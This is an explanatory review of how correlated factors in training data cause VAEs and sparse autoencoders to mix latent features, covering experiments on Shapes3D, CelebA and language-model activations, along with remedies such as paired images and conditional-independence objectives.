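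On Shapes3D the effect is large. With strong correlation, one latent typically tracked size and angle as they changed together, and another tracked the smaller deviations from that pattern, much like "height" and "matching feet". Träuble and colleagues call the difference substantial on all datasets, which seems too strong for dSprites and MPI3D, where the scores move in the predicted direction but only by 0.04 to 0.06.

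None of the six methods avoided the problem on Shapes3D. FactorVAE separated size and angle best when they were uncorrelated, with a score of 0.03, and worst at the strongest correlation, with 0.48. This could be because pushing harder for independent latents does more harm when the factors are dependent, but one method on one dataset is weak evidence for that.

Standard disentanglement scores gave little sign that size and angle were entangled. Five common scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. They average over all factors, and only one of the 15 pairs among Shapes3D's six factors was correlated. When the researchers computed the scores for the two correlated factors alone, only DCI clearly reflected the entanglement.

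The mixing also affects fairness. If one of the two factors is a protected attribute such as sex, a prediction of the other factor from entangled latents also depends on the protected attribute. In the study, the unfairness score rose as the correlation got stronger.

### Mixed latents that still handle new combinations

A model with mixed latents can still reconstruct images that break the correlation. In Träuble and colleagues' experiments, the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 correctly reconstructed large objects seen from angles that almost never occurred with large objects in training.

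A plot of its two mixed latents suggests why. Lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new combinations landed where the grid would continue. So the latents fully encoded both factors, but along the wrong axes. Four other models plotted in the paper behaved similarly, but these were the best models for their training sets, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

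The two mixed latents are fairly easy to separate after training. The researchers used a few labelled images to identify these latents, fitted a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replaced the latents with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02 per cent of Shapes3D, the score at σ = 0.2 fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and another 9,900 lowered it only to 0.15. At σ = 0.4 it fell from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

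Linear regression fails when the mixing involves more than two latents, or when a factor such as colour has no natural order. For these cases, Träuble and colleagues tried a small neural network with 1,000 labels. It reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. The labelled images came from a distribution without the correlation, so anyone using this method would first have to find examples of the rare combinations.

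### Pairs of images that differ in one factor

The other remedy acts during training and needs no labels. The model trains on pairs of images that differ in a single factor, without information about which factor it is. The Ada-GVAE algorithm compares the latents of the two images, treats the one that differs most as changed, and averages the rest so that both images share them.

In the height example, suppose two photographs show people with the same feet but different heights. The mixed model has to change both of its latents, because the height differs and the feet match the height in only one of the photographs. The algorithm lets only one latent differ, so the mixed model can't redraw both photographs correctly. A disentangled model can, because changing one factor changes only one of its latents. The pairs therefore penalise mixing directly, and this penalty can outweigh the 0.53 bits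 that mixing gains.

The 360 models trained this way on Shapes3D disentangled the factors much better, often perfectly by the DCI score, regardless of how strong the correlation was. The training pairs preserved the correlation, so when size changed, its new value was one that commonly occurred with the given angle, and the two images were often very similar. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that sometimes broke the correlation, gave the same result.

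This is the study's strongest positive finding, but suitable pairs aren't always available. Neighbouring video frames may provide them, as when a robot arm moves one joint, but nobody can photograph the same adult at two heights. Träuble and colleagues make the same point about sensitive attributes such as sex and race.

### Independence fails even with labels for every factor

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that fully annotating the data does not solve the problem as long as training still forces the latents to be independent.

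Let s₁ and s₂ be two correlated attributes and z₁ and z₂ the parts of the representation meant for them. If z₁ determined s₁ and z₂ determined s₂, then z₁ and z₂ would share at least as much information as the attributes do. Independent latents share none, so at least one of them has to miss something about its attribute. The minimum loss follows from the same reasoning:

H(s₁ | z₁) + H(s₂ | z₂) ≥ I(s₁; s₂)

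H is the uncertainty that remains about an attribute once its latent is known, and I is the mutual information. For height and feet, the remaining uncertainties must add up to at least 0.53 bits, however many labels there are.

Funke and colleagues instead require independence *conditional on each attribute*:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Correct latents meet this condition even though they are correlated, as height and foot size are. Among people of the same height, a perfect height latent has only one value, so it can't vary with the foot latent. But if the foot latent also depended on how tall a person looks, it would still rise and fall with the height latent among people with the same foot size, and training would penalise it.

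A linear example shows the difference between the objectives. The two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in training, and the model receives a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂. The percentages are the share of the attributes' variance that the model explains.

| Training objective | Estimate of s₁ uses | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.81 x₁ + 0.14 x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
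| Labels + independence | 1.07 x₁ − 0.46 x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels + conditional independence | x₁ alone | 90.9% | 90.9% |

(These results correspond to a noise variance of 0.1, not the 0.01 given in the paper.)

When trained only on labels, the model uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁, much like the pedestrian predictor that relied on the zebra crossing. Requiring independence makes the model subtract part of x₂, which worsens its estimates even on the training data. Requiring conditional independence lowers training performance by one percentage point, but performance does not drop when the correlation changes.

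### Smiling men and women

For real images there is no formula for the best solution, so Funke and colleagues trained the encoder against a discriminator network. They took images with the same value of one attribute, such as all the smiling faces, and shuffled the other parts of the representation between them. The discriminator learned to distinguish the shuffled representations from the originals, while the encoder learned to make them indistinguishable. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, the parts are independent given that attribute.

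The method was tested on CelebA portraits, selected so that the labels "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of up to 0.8. At 0.8, if each label applies to half the portraits, smiling men and unsmiling women each make up 45 per cent of the sample, while unsmiling men and smiling women each make up 5 per cent. The table gives the share of wrong predictions in each group at this correlation.

| Training objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
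|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| Labels + independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| Labels + conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If the four groups were equally common, the error rates would average about 23 per cent with labels only, 22 per cent with forced independence and 16 per cent with conditional independence. If the common and rare groups swapped frequencies, forced independence would have a slightly lower error rate than conditional independence, at 19 per cent against 21. But on data like those in training, its error rate would be 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for conditional independence.

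Conditional independence roughly halved the error for men who weren't smiling, but the model still failed almost three times as often on them as on smiling men. The method still worked better than the other two objectives with fewer labels, down to 5 per cent of the original number.

The method requires known attributes with discrete values, because it shuffles only within groups that share a value. It also needs more computation as the number of attributes and values grows, and someone has to decide which correlations the model should ignore. Funke and colleagues avoided VAEs in these experiments because the VAE objective pushes all latents towards independence, which would work against conditional independence.

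### Squares that never appear on the right

A strong correlation makes some combinations of factors rare. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) removed whole ranges of combinations from the training data and tested whether a model that had already separated the factors could handle them. In dSprites, squares never appeared in the right half of the image, although other shapes did. In Shapes3D, pill-shaped objects never had colours from the second half of the spectrum, such as blue or purple.

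To get well-separated latents, the researchers trained models to combine two images, for example by taking the shape from one and everything else from the other. Typical models had disentanglement scores above 0.95 out of 1 but still failed on the withheld combinations. For example, given a square on the right, a model would draw an ellipse in the same position.

The failure was already present in the encoder, which placed the new images near combinations it had been trained on. It therefore did not arise only because the decoder had never produced such images. Montero and colleagues then dropped the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values, which makes it disentangled by construction on the training data. This encoder misplaced the withheld combinations in the same way, despite complete factor labels for all the others.

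Models succeeded when the factors affected separate parts of the picture. After training without any images that combined warm floor colours with cold wall colours, they handled the combination well, because they could infer the floor colour from some pixels and the wall colour from others. With the squares, shape and position together determine the same pixels. The digit tasks are like the floors and walls, since a shared extractor processes one digit at a time and pairing a digit with a new one doesn't change its image. A person crossing in front of a vehicle is closer to the squares, because the person hides part of the vehicle.

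This seems to conflict with the slanted grid, which did extend to new combinations of size and viewing angle. All of Montero and colleagues' failures involved shape, so shape may be harder to recombine. They tested whether the models failed because shape takes discrete values, but a model with discrete latents also failed. The studies also removed combinations differently. Träuble and colleagues made them gradually rarer away from a diagonal, while Montero and colleagues removed a whole block. Neither experiment shows whether the results differ because of shape or because of how combinations were removed.

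### Sparse autoencoders on correlated features

More recent experiments ask a similar question about language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations. Many researchers assume that each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that a model has many more features than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions without labels. It approximates an activation vector a by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

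â = W f + b

The columns of W are the directions, f contains the strengths of the latents, most of them zero, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖², while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small. The latents don't have to be independent, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply, but correlated features can still get mixed for a different reason.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) began with artificial activations containing only two features, at right angles to each other. The first feature was present 25 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the second occurred. They gave the SAE a single latent, so it could represent only one feature properly.

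| Second feature, when the first is present | Second feature, when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the latent is active exactly when the first feature is present. Squared error is smallest when the reconstruction contains the average amount of the second feature in each case, so the best amount to add to the latent's direction is

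P(second | first) − P(second | no first)

For the four rows this gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, all with the right sign. In the second row, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, not far from 0.2.

The correct direction therefore does not minimize the loss, just as the disentangled VAE did not. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by computing the loss for every mixture of two features when the second occurs only with the first. In one of their cases, the first feature is present alone 30 per cent of the time and both are present 10 per cent of the time. Without a sparsity penalty or a constant, a latent that represents only the first feature has an average squared error of 0.10. Mixing in the second feature at about 30 per cent of the first's weight reduces the error to 0.07. With the sparsity penalty they tried, the same mixture still had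 the lowest loss.

They call this feature hedging, and it comes from having too few latents. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features whenever they were merely correlated. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, a second latent led to another known error, absorption, where a general latent does not activate because a more specific one is active. For instance, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York because New York has its own latent.

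### Hedging in real language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested indirectly. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained SAEs on the activations of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents on the same text. The hedging score measures how far the original latents' directions moved along the new latents' directions, relative to the copy, minus the movement along random directions.

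On Gemma, the researchers tried SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far stronger in the narrow ones, especially at 4,096 latents and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

The toy experiment is more convincing than the measurement on language models. The measurement uses random directions for comparison, which is lenient because old and new latents both lie where the activations vary most, so some movement along the new directions could have other causes. Still, the clear decrease with width matches the toy model's prediction.

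Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs require small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because each small group behaves like a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues weighted the groups so that the two errors partly cancel, which gave nearly perfect latents in a toy example. On Gemma, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures of latent quality. However, no single weight can cancel both errors for every feature.

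Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, have since built a much larger artificial test with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including correlated features and hierarchies. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than there are features. None of the five designs they trained recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs found the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while another design reconstructed the activations well without learning the true features. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE has learned the right concepts, just as a high label score didn't show this for models in the digit tasks.

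Theory also suggests that the training data matter. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that one of the conditions for an SAE to have a nearly unique solution is sufficiently varied combinations of concepts. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue that interference between two features depends on how often they are active together, as well as on the angle between their directions.

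### How much correlation is too much?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and repeated some of them to create chosen correlations, such as one between positive sentiment and science. They then tested SAEs and supervised classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

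The supervised classifiers and one type of SAE performed about the same at all correlations up to 0.5, but found the concepts less well beyond that. SAEs trained on differences between pairs of sentences continued to find them well up to 1.0. Pairs had also fixed this problem for the VAEs, probably for the same reason, since they contain information about single changes that the frequencies of individual examples don't.

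Most SAE latents responded to only one concept, although a concept was often spread over about ten latents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on hedging, because hedging happens only when an SAE has too few latents, and an SAE has plenty when only four concepts vary.

But latents that look separate can still have mixed effects. When Mueller and colleagues increased the latent most associated with one concept, the model's representation of other concepts changed too. For a standard SAE on Pythia, the average effect on the intended concept was about 0.3 times the combined effect on the others. Raising the correlation in the training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed this ratio, and across the other SAEs and Gemma the ratio rose in some cases and fell in others. Correlation in the SAE's training data is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these side effects.
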